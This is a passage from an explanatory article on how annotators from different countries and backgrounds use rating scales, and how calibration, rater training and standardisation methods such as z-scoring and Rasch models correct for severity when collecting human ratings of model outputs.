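National characteristics can explain most of the variance in extreme responding between countries but little of the variance between people. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study in which national characteristics, such as corruption, explained 74.5% of the variance "at the country level". If differences between countries make up 8.2% of the total variance, as they did among the students, national characteristics explain only about 6% of the variance between people.

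Small national differences can still distort comparisons of national averages, because averaging over many people removes most of the personal variation. Mõttus and colleagues also asked the students to rate their own conscientiousness. Extreme responding correlated with these ratings at only 0.20 among individuals, but at 0.70 among the sample averages. When the researchers used regression to remove the effect of response styles, individuals' corrected scores correlated at 0.98 with the originals, but the correlation for the samples' rankings was 0.68. Hong Kong rose 11 places out of 22, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell 7.

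The correction also weakened a puzzling result, that students in richer countries rated themselves as less conscientious. The correlation between the samples' average self-ratings and national income per person went from −0.71 to −0.33. But regression removes everything that two measures have in common. If students in some countries really are more conscientious and also use the ends of the scale more, the correction removes part of the real difference.

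### Language and education

The language of a questionnaire can change how people use its scale. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, people who answer in a second language generally acquiesce less, choose the endpoints less often and choose the midpoint more often. An annotator who works in English as a second language may therefore have a lower slope than they would in their first language.

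Language can also change the opinions people express. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, gave business students in 14 countries a questionnaire in either English or their own language. She standardised each student's answers within each topic to remove differences in scale use, then compared the two language versions on questions where a country's answers differed from Britain's. The averages still differed significantly between versions in 25 of 51 comparisons about cultural values and 16 of 34 about ideal jobs, but only 5 of 21 about why students chose their courses. Translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, or students may have thought about their values differently in English.

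Most studies in Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's review found that more educated people show weaker response styles, although two found no effect on extreme responding. So if a developer hires graduates in one country and people with less schooling in another, the effect of education could look like an effect of culture. Using only students, as Mõttus and colleagues did, reduces this problem but makes the results less representative of each country.

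### Comparing yourself with your neighbours

People may also give misleading answers because they judge themselves by local standards. A fairly punctual person in a very punctual society may feel unpunctual. In a simple version of this reference-group effect,

score = 4 + (x − m)

where x is the person's punctuality and m is the average in their society. If one society averages 3 and another averages 6, people in both give themselves an average score of 4. The scores still show who is more punctual within each society, but the gap between the societies has disappeared.

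*What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) examined this with measures of collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. Experts agreed that East Asians were more collectivistic than North Americans, but questionnaires didn't show it. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom people compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds in the same country also differed more than people in different countries did, as expected if those in the same country share a standard. The argument depends partly on the experts being right, and they might have been repeating a stereotype.

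Other evidence that standards differ between countries is weaker. If they do differ, students in a country with demanding standards should give low ratings both to themselves and to the fictional people. But in an earlier analysis of the same data, Mõttus and colleagues found no consistent relationship between countries' average self-ratings and their average ratings of the fictional people. The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* describes the effect as widely discussed but under-examined.

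Annotators would compare a text with other texts. For example, someone rating an answer's politeness may compare it with how people around them speak. This resembles the range effects described earlier, but the comparison set comes from everyday life, so showing every annotator the same mix of responses wouldn't remove the effect.

### Anchoring vignettes

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed a way to correct for differences in standards. Respondents rate themselves and several hypothetical people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Everyone sees the same descriptions, so respondents who rate them differently are using the scale differently. The researcher interprets each self-rating relative to that respondent's ratings of the vignettes.

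Suppose Mara and Tom rate how tidy they are from 1 to 7, and then rate three fictional people, from the least tidy to the tidiest.

| | Self | Vignette 1 | Vignette 2 | Vignette 3 | Position of self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Between vignettes 2 and 3 |
| Tom | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Above vignette 3 |

Mara's raw score is higher than Tom's, but she places herself below the tidiest fictional person, while he places himself above that person. Three vignettes give seven possible positions: below all three, level with one of them, between two neighbours, or above all three. Counting from the bottom, Mara is at position 5 and Tom is at position 7, so the correction reverses their order.

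This works neatly only if respondents rate the vignettes in the expected order. Someone who rates them 4, 3 and 6 and themselves 3 is level with vignette 2 but below vignette 1, so their position could be anything from 1 to 4. King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that estimates how use of the scale varies with characteristics such as country and age. With this model, only some respondents have to rate the vignettes, which makes surveys cheaper.

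The method relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. If Tom is strict about strangers but generous to himself, the correction exaggerates his tidiness. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the vignettes as describing the same levels of tidiness.

The students' ratings provide a partial test of response consistency. Students' extreme responding on the vignettes correlated at only 0.26 with their extreme responding about themselves, and the correlation for midpoint responding was 0.15. Some weakness is expected, because the students answered only six questions about themselves and some really do have extreme traits. Across sample averages, the correlation for extreme responding was much higher, at 0.71. Vignettes may therefore be better at correcting national averages than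 one person's score.

Translation can threaten vignette equivalence. Mõttus and colleagues had their materials translated back into English to check the meaning, but the Changchun and Beijing versions were translated independently. Some of the unusually extreme ratings in Changchun could come from stronger wording in the version used there.

### What this means for annotators

The respondents in these studies described themselves, gave their opinions or rated fictional people. The results suggest that annotators from different countries may use scales differently, but they don't show how large the differences are when people score a model's answers. PRISM's participants rated answers in their own conversations, so its national averages reflect taste and choice of topic as well as scale use.

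We can remove the last of these by having people in several countries rate the same texts. Suppose people in four countries rate how offensive four posts are, from 1 to 7, and these are the averages.

| Post | Country K | Country L | Country M | Country N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Crude joke | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Mockery of a religion | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Threat | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

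Compared with Country K, Country L has a higher offset and Country M has a steeper slope. Raters in Country N differ from those in Country K on only one post, and they rate mockery of a religion as worse than a threat. No offset or positive slope can reverse the order of two posts, so with enough raters the reversal is good evidence of a difference in values.

Country L's ratings are harder to interpret, because its people may use higher numbers for the same level of offense, or they may find all four posts more offensive. We can't tell which from rankings, since L and K put the posts in the same order. Harzing found that asking people to rank options eliminated the response styles she studied, but a ranking also discards any real difference in how offensive people find the whole set.

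A developer could add 10 to 14 unrelated questions and check whether people in Country L give high scores there too. If they do, a habit of giving high scores is the more likely explanation. The developer could also ask annotators whether each post should be removed, because that decision has a concrete meaning and depends less on how each person interprets a 5. If annotators are bilingual, randomly assigning the language of the instructions would show how much of the gap comes from language.

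Anchor responses can serve as vignettes, with an advantage over self-ratings. The anchors and the other responses are both texts, so annotators have less reason to treat them differently. Vignette equivalence is harder to satisfy. Suppose people in two countries use the scale identically, but those in the first consider a blunt, accurate anchor response a 5 and those in the second consider it a 3. Adding two points to all the second group's scores would make the anchor scores match, but would make that group's scores for every other response two points too high. An anchor for measuring scale use should therefore be a response whose quality people in both countries agree on, such as a sum with an obviously wrong answer.

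## Can training make raters use the scale alike?

A developer can also use anchor responses to teach annotators the scale before they start work. Psychologists have studied one way of doing this, frame-of-reference training, since Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes how the trainer defines each criterion and explains what work at each level looks like. Trainees then score practice cases, and the trainer tells them the agreed scores and the reasons for them.

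Suppose a developer is training annotators to score factual accuracy from 1 to 7. One practice answer gets the main point right but misdates a minor event, and experts have agreed that it deserves a 5. Annotator G gives it a 2 because she treats any error as serious. Annotator H gives it a 7 because the main point is right. The trainer explains that a minor error costs two points and an error that changes the conclusion costs at least four. The trainer then has them score a different answer, to check that they have learned the rule and not just the score for the first answer. Telling G to be more generous would have been quicker, but she might then have raised her scores for answers with serious errors too.

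### Warning raters about errors

An older method, rater error training, comes close to telling G to be more generous. Trainers described halo and leniency and asked raters to avoid them. Many studies found less of both afterwards, and the benefits of one workshop that Latham, Wexley and Pursell ran in 1975 lasted six months. But according to Stamoulis, only three published studies before 1981 checked whether the ratings had become more accurate. None found an improvement, and in one, accuracy sometimes fell.

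Bernardin and Buckley's explanation was that trainees learn a new response style, in which they give lower scores and vary them more between criteria. If four answers deserve scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7, a rater who has learned to see a high average as a sign of leniency might give 3, 4, 4 and 5. These scores look less lenient, but each is two points too low. Likewise, a rater who avoids giving an answer similar scores for accuracy and coherence will remove true halo along with illusory halo.

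### Does frame-of-reference training improve accuracy?

Woehr and Huffcutt's (1994) meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared how four kinds of training, including these two, affect halo, leniency, and the accuracy of ratings and of observation. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated it in *Rater training revisited* with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

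Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to experts' scores, and frame-of-reference training teaches raters the experts' standard. If the experts overvalue confident answers, trainees who learn to do the same will count as more accurate. So the research shows that raters can learn a standard, but not that the standard is good.

The training doesn't always have a detectable effect, either. In *The effect of rater training*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, but the trial was also small enough to miss an effect. With two equal groups, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more between the groups' averages.

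Stamoulis found that training didn't improve accuracy more for raters with unusual standards than for typical raters. Bernardin and Buckley had expected the unusual raters to benefit most, and advised identifying them first. If that were so, a developer could save money by training only them.

### Which errors training reduces

Stamoulis measured accuracy with four components that Cronbach had defined in 1955. Let t_ic be the experts' score for response i on criterion c. The rater's error splits into four parts:

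y_ic − t_ic = m + u_i + v_c + w_ic

The term m is the average error over all the scores. Cronbach called it elevation, and it corresponds to severity or leniency. The other terms are the additional error for a response (u_i), a criterion (v_c), and one response on one criterion (w_ic). Stamoulis reports that frame-of-reference training improved the measures based on u, v and w, but doesn't list elevation among the improvements.

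Suppose experts give one answer a 3 for accuracy and a 5 for coherence, and give another a 5 and a 7. A rater gives the first answer a 3 and a 3, and the second a 3 and a 5. The errors are 0, −2, −2 and −2, so the average error is −1.5 and the mean squared error is 3. Adding 1.5 to every score reduces the mean squared error to 0.75. The remaining 0.75 comes from u, v and w, and adding a constant cannot remove it.

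Studies of language examiners show a similar pattern. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998), eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays before and after training. The inexperienced raters started out more severe and less consistent. After training, the gap between the two groups was smaller and most raters were more consistent with themselves, but significant differences in severity remained. All 16 raters were trained, so practice alone might explain some of the gain. The TestDaF raters described earlier also differed widely in severity despite their training.

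Much of the effect credited to rater training may come from seeing examples. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers who scored a speaking test. In the first session, before they had been trained or seen the scoring guide, their severity and consistency were already typical of working examiners. Davis suggests that the sample responses in that session may have been enough for them to apply the scale. Training then increased their agreement.

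Short training can help less experienced raters, though perhaps not for long. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained raters judged 112 recordings from TOEFL, an English test. About 20% of the variance in their scores came partly from their backgrounds and attitudes, and whether they were native speakers mattered most. Brief online training greatly reduced this influence in a subsample of very severe and very lenient raters. Some of them may have been extreme partly by chance and would have moved towards the average without training. The paper claims a benefit only "in the short run", and rater drift can undo training during a long campaign.

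### Calibration sets in translation

Translation researchers have combined training with a correction for the differences in severity that remain. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether a system translated Hindi as well as it translated Portuguese. Different people have to score each language, so a gap between the scores could come from how severely each group rates.

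The first step was to narrow the criterion. On the five-point XSTS scale, raters judge how much of the meaning a translation preserves and largely ignore fluency. In a test with a four-point version, agreement between raters averaged a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for a more general quality scale. But agreement was higher with XSTS in only 7 of the 12 language directions.

Even trained professional translators varied widely in how they applied the scale. Licht and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same calibration set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair contained a machine translation and a human translation of the same sentence. All the evaluators knew English, so they could score these pairs whatever other language they worked in. Evaluators in earlier rounds had agreed on the scores.

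The correction for each language is a constant:

shift = agreed average − evaluators' average on the calibration set

If the agreed average is 3.0 and the evaluators average 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from those evaluators' scores for the real task. In a study of 14 languages, some shifts were large enough to change the order.

| Translation into English from | Raw score | Adjusted score | Rank before | Rank after |
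|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 | 1 | 3 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | 4.47 | 2 | 5 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | 4.65 | 5 | 2 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 4.19 | 10 | 7 |

Licht and colleagues had no true scores to check the adjustment against. They had expected Portuguese to do well because it is close to English and had plenty of training data, and the adjustment moved it above Hindi. The scores' correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality also rose from 0.80 to 0.85 over both directions of translation. That measure depends on how literal the reference translation is, so the increase is modest support for the adjustment.

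The researchers also tried fitting both a slope and a shift. This required another fixed point, so they used the scores for human translations, which they assumed were equally good in every language. The correlation was slightly lower, at 0.84, and the average for translations from Georgian was 0.90, below the scale's minimum of 1. A more flexible correction can do worse if it relies on a doubtful assumption.

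Even the simple shift assumes that people are as strict when they compare two English sentences as when they compare a Hindi sentence with an English one. Licht and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which also applies to anchoring vignettes. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a larger project, later used the method, also with a calibration set of 1,000 sentences.

### What a shift can't fix

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined calibration sets from a 2022 translation competition. For each of six language pairs, 8 to 17 annotators scored the same roughly 100 sentences on a slider from 0 to 100. One English–Japanese annotator gave no score below 52. Another scored every sentence from 83 to 87. A third placed nearly all scores close to three of the slider's seven tick marks.

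Adding a constant to the second annotator's scores won't recover distinctions that the annotator never made. The annotators also often disagreed about which sentences were better. The median rank correlation between two annotators ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech. Some of this disagreement may be because the translations were similar in quality, since small scoring errors can reverse the ranking of sentences that are almost equally good.

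Knowles and Lo point out that the instructions didn't tell annotators whether to use the whole slider or stay near the marks, so both habits were reasonable. They suggest explaining how to use the slider, showing examples with expected scores, or showing pairs of translations and explaining why their scores should differ. They don't know whether instructions would overcome people's preferences. Annotators mostly kept the same habits after the calibration set, so a developer could use such a set to find people who need more instruction.

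The calibration items need a suitable mix of quality levels and a context similar to the real task's. A set with only excellent and terrible translations would make most annotators look like extreme responders. Knowles and Lo found that annotators gave a sentence slightly lower scores after seeing deliberately damaged translations of the sentences before it. So if the calibration set contains damaged text and the real task doesn't, the estimated offset could be too low.

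### Letting only some annotators in

Developers can also use calibration to decide whose ratings to include. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba collected scores for a reward model that judges AI-generated images. Annotators scored each image on four criteria, including realism and how well it matched the prompt. A guide showed 15 to 20 example images for each of five levels on each criterion. Annotators looked for the examples most like the new image, then compared images made from the same prompt and adjusted scores by half a point where they could see a difference. Quality-control staff reviewed the results, and only annotators whose audited accuracy exceeded a preset threshold contributed to the training data.

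Auditing more scores per annotator makes such a threshold less likely to fail annotators who are accurate enough or pass those who aren't. If a developer audits 50 scores per annotator and requires 80% to be correct, an annotator who is right 85% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing, and one who is right 75% of the time has about a 26% chance of passing.

Jin and colleagues also kept adding difficult cases to the guide and replacing less typical examples. This helps with images that nobody anticipated, but the meaning of a 4 may change as the project goes on. Rescoring some early images under the final guide would show whether it did.

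The reward model is not given the guide, which Jin and colleagues estimate would take about 307,000 tokens (the small units in which a model processes its input). It also isn't given the other images from the same prompt, which annotators used to make the half-point changes. The larger of the team's two models predicted human preferences with 89.6% accuracy on test data that the team had annotated itself. This result shows how well the model learned the team's standard, which people outside the team may not share.

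Essay scoring uses a gentler version of this system. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes how testing organisations mix expert-scored responses into raters' ordinary work. Raters who disagree with the experts too often may get more training before any dismissal, and other raters may rescore their work.

### Whose standard should raters learn?

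Training and audits can suppress informed disagreement as well as mistakes. Knowles and Lo warn that selecting annotators for agreement could remove valid differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects. A translation that is ideal in one dialect may be wrong in another. If most of the experts speak the first dialect, an annotator who speaks the second can fail the audit for correctly rating that translation low.

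How serious this is depends on whether the criterion has an agreed meaning. If the question is whether an answer gives the right date, G and H should learn the same rule, and nobody loses a legitimate opinion. If the question is whether an answer is helpful, one annotator may value information and another emotional support. Training both to reward information will make their scores agree, but that agreement isn't evidence of what users want.

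Making a scoring guide clearer can change what raters measure. The Center for Assessment cites an example in which a score of 3 originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version required the right concept and two supporting details. Revisions like this improved agreement by up to 30%, reportedly without making the scores less valid. But raters no longer had to judge thoroughness. A shallow explanation that met both requirements could earn a 3, which could be a problem, depending on the test's purpose.

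A developer can look for legitimate disagreement by collecting scores before the training and asking annotators for their reasons. If annotators change their scores once they notice a wrong date, their first scores were mistaken. If they still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, the developer could split the criterion, for example into "informative" and "supportive", and train annotators on each separately.

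### Training or statistics?

Training and statistical correction reduce different errors, so which one helps more depends on which errors are larger. Suppose differences in severity add 0.5 to the variance of a single score and inconsistency adds 1.0, for a total of 1.5. Correcting perfectly for severity lowers the total to 1.0. Training that halves the variance from inconsistency but leaves severity alone also lowers it to 1.0. Doing both lowers it to 0.5.

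Without the training, reaching 0.5 would take two corrected ratings of every response. If an annotator rates 1,000 responses at three minutes each, the extra ratings take another 50 hours, far longer than even a full day of training. For an annotator who rates only 50 responses, the extra ratings take two and a half hours, so a day of training takes more time than it saves. Training also suits large projects better because the work of preparing examples and agreeing on their scores is mostly fixed.

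Statistical correction also requires extra rating work if it relies on a separate calibration set. Licht and colleagues' evaluators scored 1,000 calibration pairs, almost as many as the 1,012 translations they judged in each direction. If the differences between an evaluator's scores and the agreed scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average difference can be estimated from 1,000 pairs with a standard error of 0.03. With 100 pairs, the standard error would be 0.1, still small enough to detect the 0.3-point leniency of the Hindi evaluators.

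In Knowles and Lo's data, a calibration set of 100 sentences made up about 3% of the work for a typical English–Chinese annotator, who scored 3,600 others, and 11% for a typical English–Japanese annotator, who scored 800 others. A developer who already has several people rate each response can estimate each rater's severity from those shared ratings, without a separate calibration set.

If a developer uses both training and correction, the correction should come second, because training may change an annotator's severity. The correction should also use anchor responses that didn't appear in the training. Annotator G now knows that the answer with the misdated event is a 5, so her score for that answer no longer shows how strict she is.

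## Does standardising each rater's scores fix the problem?

A developer without a calibration set can still try to remove severity by standardising, which means expressing each score relative to the same rater's other scores. This takes a few lines of code and needs no expert scores.

The simplest version, mean-centring, subtracts the rater's average m_j from each of the rater's scores. Z-scoring also divides by the rater's standard deviation s_j:

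centred score = y_ij − m_j

z_ij = (y_ij − m_j) / s_j

Rank-based mapping uses only the order of the scores. The developer turns each score into a percentile p_ij, which is the share of the rater's scores that are lower plus half the share that are equal. The next step is to find the point on a standard bell curve that has this share of the curve below it:

rank-based score = Φ⁻¹(p_ij)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A rater who gives four different scores has percentiles of 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. For the three raters in the earlier table, who all scored R1 to R4, the methods give these results.

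| Rater | Raw scores | Mean-centred | Z-scores | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.15, −0.32, 0.32, 1.15 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.15, −0.32, 0.32, 1.15 |
| C | 3, 4, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −1.15, 0, 0, 1.15 |

All three methods make A and B identical. Mean-centring leaves C's scores closer together than theirs, while z-scoring gives C about the same spread.

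Rank-based mapping also works for raters who use the scale nonlinearly, since any two raters who rank the responses in the same order get the same results. But it discards the distances between scores. A rater who gives 1, 2, 3 and 7 ends up with the same values as A, even if the last response was far better than the rest.

Z-scoring keeps the shape of each rater's distribution, so it can't make a rater who mostly uses the ends of the scale comparable to one who mostly uses the middle. It can also magnify trivial differences. Knowles and Lo describe an annotator who rated every translation between 83 and 87 out of 100: two at 83, 18 at 84, 51 at 85, 27 at 86 and two at 87. The standard deviation is about 0.8, so one point on the slider, which may be only six pixels, becomes 1.3 standard deviations. For an annotator with a standard deviation of 25 points, the same movement is 0.04 standard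 deviations.

A rater's standard deviation reflects random error as well as slope. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1. A rater with a slope of 1 and no random error has the same standard deviation as a rater with a slope of 0.5 and random error with a standard deviation of 0.87. Z-scoring therefore divides both raters' scores by the same number, although a one-point improvement in quality raises the first rater's scores by twice as much.

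### When raters score different responses

Suppose A scores only R3 and R4, giving them a 6 and a 7, and B scores only R1 and R2, giving them a 1 and a 2. The raw scores put all four responses in the right order. After z-scoring, R1 and R3 both have −1, and R2 and R4 both have +1. R2 now looks as good as R4 and better than R3.

The reason becomes clear if we put the rater's line into the formula for z. Ignoring random error, m_j is a_j times the average quality of the responses that rater j scored, plus b_j. The standard deviation s_j is a_j times the standard deviation of their quality. The offset and slope cancel, leaving

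z_ij = (q_i − Q_j) / S_j

where Q_j and S_j are the mean and standard deviation of quality among the responses that rater j scored. Z-scores are comparable between raters only if Q_j and S_j are the same for everyone. In other words, every rater must have seen a comparable sample of responses.

Raw scores aren't necessarily safer. They gave the right order here because the lenient rater happened to get the better responses. If A had scored R1 and R2 while B scored R3 and R4, the raw scores would have been 4, 5, 3 and 4, which puts the second-worst response first. Z-scoring would again give −1, 1, −1 and 1, which puts fewer pairs in the wrong order.

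In the earlier length example, short responses averaged 3 and equally good long ones averaged 5 because different teams scored them. Centring each team's scores removes that gap.

But suppose the long responses really were one point better. The raw means would be 3 and 6, and centring would still reduce the three-point gap to zero, so the error would fall from two points to one. If the long responses were three points better, the raw gap would be five points, and centring would increase the error from two points to three. When the split between teams is complete, centring helps only if the difference in severity is larger than the difference in quality, and the developer doesn't know whether it is.

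Centring removes less of the true difference when the split is only partial. If three quarters of one team's responses are long, three quarters of the other's are short, and long responses are truly one point better, the raw gap is two points and the centred gap is 0.75. Centring removes the extra point caused by the difference between teams, but also a quarter of the true point. The gap within each team is exactly one point, so a model that estimates the effects of team and length together would recover the true gap.

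### Raters with only a few scores

Even with random assignment, raters who score only a few responses can get unusually good or bad ones by chance. Suppose an annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, mostly because the responses vary in quality. The average of five scores then has a standard error of

1.5 / √5 = 0.67

If annotators' real offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, this average estimates an annotator's severity less accurately than assuming that every annotator is typical. The expected squared error is 0.45 for the average and 0.25 for the assumption. The average becomes more accurate only after nine ratings.

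Shrinkage does better than either. The best multiplier for the estimate is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45) = 0.36

If an annotator averages one point below everyone else over five responses, the developer should add 0.36 points to the annotator's scores instead of a full point, which reduces the expected squared error to 0.16. With 100 ratings, the correction rises to 0.92 points, so shrinkage makes little difference.

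Standard deviations also take more data to estimate. An estimate from five scores is typically off by about a third. If a rater gives only two scores and they differ, the z-scores are always −1 and +1, whether the raw scores were 6 and 7 or 1 and 7. A developer with few ratings per rater may do better to correct only the offsets.

Shrinkage helps when small samples are unrepresentative by chance, but not when the assignment is systematically uneven. In the length example, with thousands of ratings per team, the multiplier would be almost 1, and the correction would still remove nearly all of any true difference between short and long responses.

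### Translation rankings

Researchers who compare machine translation systems have used z-scores for years. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) explored ratings on a continuous scale from paid online workers in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The same team explains how to standardise such ratings in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* Each worker scored batches of 100 translations, with roughly equal numbers from every system in each batch. This gave the workers comparable samples, so the z-scores mostly removed differences between workers.

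The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) adopted this kind of rating as its main method in 2017 and ranked systems by their average z-scores. In 2019 it began showing annotators sentences within whole documents, each translated by a single system. A batch still had about 100 sentences, so it often couldn't include every system. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, examined how this affected the rankings.

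Standardising gives a mediocre translation a higher z-score when the others in its batch are bad. In the paper's example, a score of 50 has a z-score of 0 among 25, 50, 50 and 75, but 0.39 among 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 among 25, 50, 75 and 100. (These figures use n − 1 in the standard deviation, while those for A, B and C use n.) The batches did differ in this way. In 2019, between 38% and 62% of the annotators who rated translations out of English saw any human translations, depending on the language.

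If z-scores removed only differences between annotators, deleting one system's scores wouldn't change the order of the others. Knowles deleted various scores from the 2018–2020 data, recalculated the z-scores and counted the language pairs in which the order of the remaining systems changed.

| Scores deleted | Sentences in isolation | Sentences in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
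| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Raw averages can't change in this way, because a system's raw average depends only on its own scores, though those scores also reflect how severe its annotators were. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping ranks. But in 12 of the 25 document-based rankings, deleting the human translations also changed which groups of systems were significantly different.

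Knowles compared two English-to-German systems from 2020, AFRL and PROMT_NMT, in an example chosen for being dramatic. Lowering the scores of the human translations changed which system was significantly ahead, even though both systems' raw scores stayed the same. Dividing the human scores by 1.25 or 1.5 put AFRL significantly ahead, and dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead.

WMT also sometimes calculated the mean and standard deviation for each batch instead of each annotator. The same annotator's 70 could then be above average in one batch and below average in another. Knowles and Lo compared annotators' raw scores with these z-scores. The rank correlation was usually above 0.9 but as low as 0.76 for some annotators, so standardising had changed the annotators' own rankings of the translations.

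Their preferred remedy is to calculate each annotator's mean and standard deviation from a calibration set that everyone scores, then use them to standardise the rest of that annotator's scores. This would fix the example with A and B. Suppose both raters score R1 and R4 as anchor responses. A gives them a 4 and a 7, with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. B gives them a 1 and a 4, with a mean of 2.5 and the same standard deviation. A's 6 for R3 becomes 0.33 and B's 2 for R2 becomes −0.33, so the four responses now have scores of −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, in the right order and evenly spaced. The method works because the shared anchors link the raters.

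### Does standardising make results more reliable?

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of standardisation methods. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. A formula converted the errors into penalty points according to their type and seriousness. Three translators scored each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing different translators' scores.

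They measured how often a repeat study agreed with the first about the direction of every significant difference between systems. They then compared four treatments:

- leaving the scores alone
- multiplying each rater's scores so that all raters had the same mean
- doing the same but giving more weight to raters who found more errors
- z-scoring

Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but how much they helped depended on the study design. In the design that Riley and colleagues recommend, one rater scores every system's translation of a document, and raters share the work equally. With this design, the gain was generally modest for English–Chinese and quite small for English–German when the study included many documents. Each rater's severity already affects all systems equally, but Z-scores can still help because harsh raters give more penalty points and would otherwise dominate the averages.

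Standardising helped more when a few raters did most of the scoring, or when different raters scored different systems' translations of the same document. In the second case, equalising the means helped almost as much as z-scoring, while the weighting based on errors found helped little. Having one rater score all translations of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with assigning translations freely. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only "weakly", because the largest gains come in designs they advise against.

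These simulations assigned translations to raters at random, so they don't show what happens when one rater systematically gets better ones. The researchers also acknowledge that a ranking can be stable without being accurate.

Standardising may not change the conclusion. *ELQA* (Behzad, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) lists both raw averages and z-scores for five sources of answers to questions about English. On both criteria, the raw averages and z-scores rank the sources in the same order.

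### Standardised scores as training targets

Developers also use standardised ratings to train models. In *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 people rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 while varying the answers' accuracy, conciseness, speed and pauses. They collected 15,768 ratings over 292 sessions of 54 answers each, then z-scored the ratings separately for each person and criterion. They removed 594 ratings as outliers, partly by excluding people whose rankings correlated with the group's at less than 0.5. They then rescaled the z-scores to a range of 1 to 5, averaged them and used the averages to train a model that predicts user satisfaction.

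A standardised score shows how an answer compared with the others the same person rated, but no longer shows whether that person thought it was good. Someone who gives half the answers a 4 and half a 5 has z-scores of −1 and +1, as does someone who gives half a 1 and half a 2. After standardising, a 4 from the first person is equal to a 1 from the second. For the same reason, if a developer standardises each month's ratings separately, the average will be zero every month, however much the models improve.

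In *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used rank-based mapping to prepare targets for a reward model that scores written critiques of edited images for logic, accuracy and usefulness. Five trained raters scored each of 113,898 critiques from 1 to 5. The team excluded one rater who gave mostly high scores with almost no variation. They converted each remaining rater's scores to percentiles because the scores didn't follow a bell curve. For each critique, they then averaged the four percentiles and converted the average to a point on the bell curve.

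Suppose one rater gives 35% of critiques a score below 4 and 40% a 4. A 4 from this rater is at the 55th percentile (35% plus half of 40%). A more generous rater gives 40% of critiques a score below 5 and the other 60% a 5, so a 5 from this rater is at the 70th percentile (40% plus half of 60%). The one-point gap between the two scores becomes a gap of 15 percentile points.

All the raters were assigned the same critiques, so the assumption that their samples are comparable holds almost exactly. *ReasonEdit* reports that this method did slightly better than raw averages or z-scores in a leave-one-out correlation test. That result supports using the method when all raters are assigned the same items, but gives little reason to expect the same benefit when each rater scores a different few hundred responses.

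Neither better agreement between raters nor a more stable ranking of systems guarantees a better reward model. A direct test would train two reward models on the same ratings, one with raw scores and one with standardised scores, and compare how well they predict the choices new people make between two responses shown side by side. Testing on held-out ratings would be unfair, because whether those ratings were raw or standardised, they would favour the model trained on the same kind of score.

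## How does a many-facet Rasch model separate the rater from the response?

Standardising compares each score only with the same rater's other scores, so it can't distinguish a severe rater from one who received worse responses. A many-facet Rasch model estimates rater severity, response quality and criterion difficulty together, and uses the responses that raters have in common to separate severity from quality. Georg Rasch published the basic model in 1960 for test questions with right and wrong answers, and Linacre extended it to raters in 1989.

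### The equation

Let P_k be the probability that a rater gives a response the score k on one criterion. The model compares each score with the score just below it:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_i − δ_c − ρ_j − τ_k

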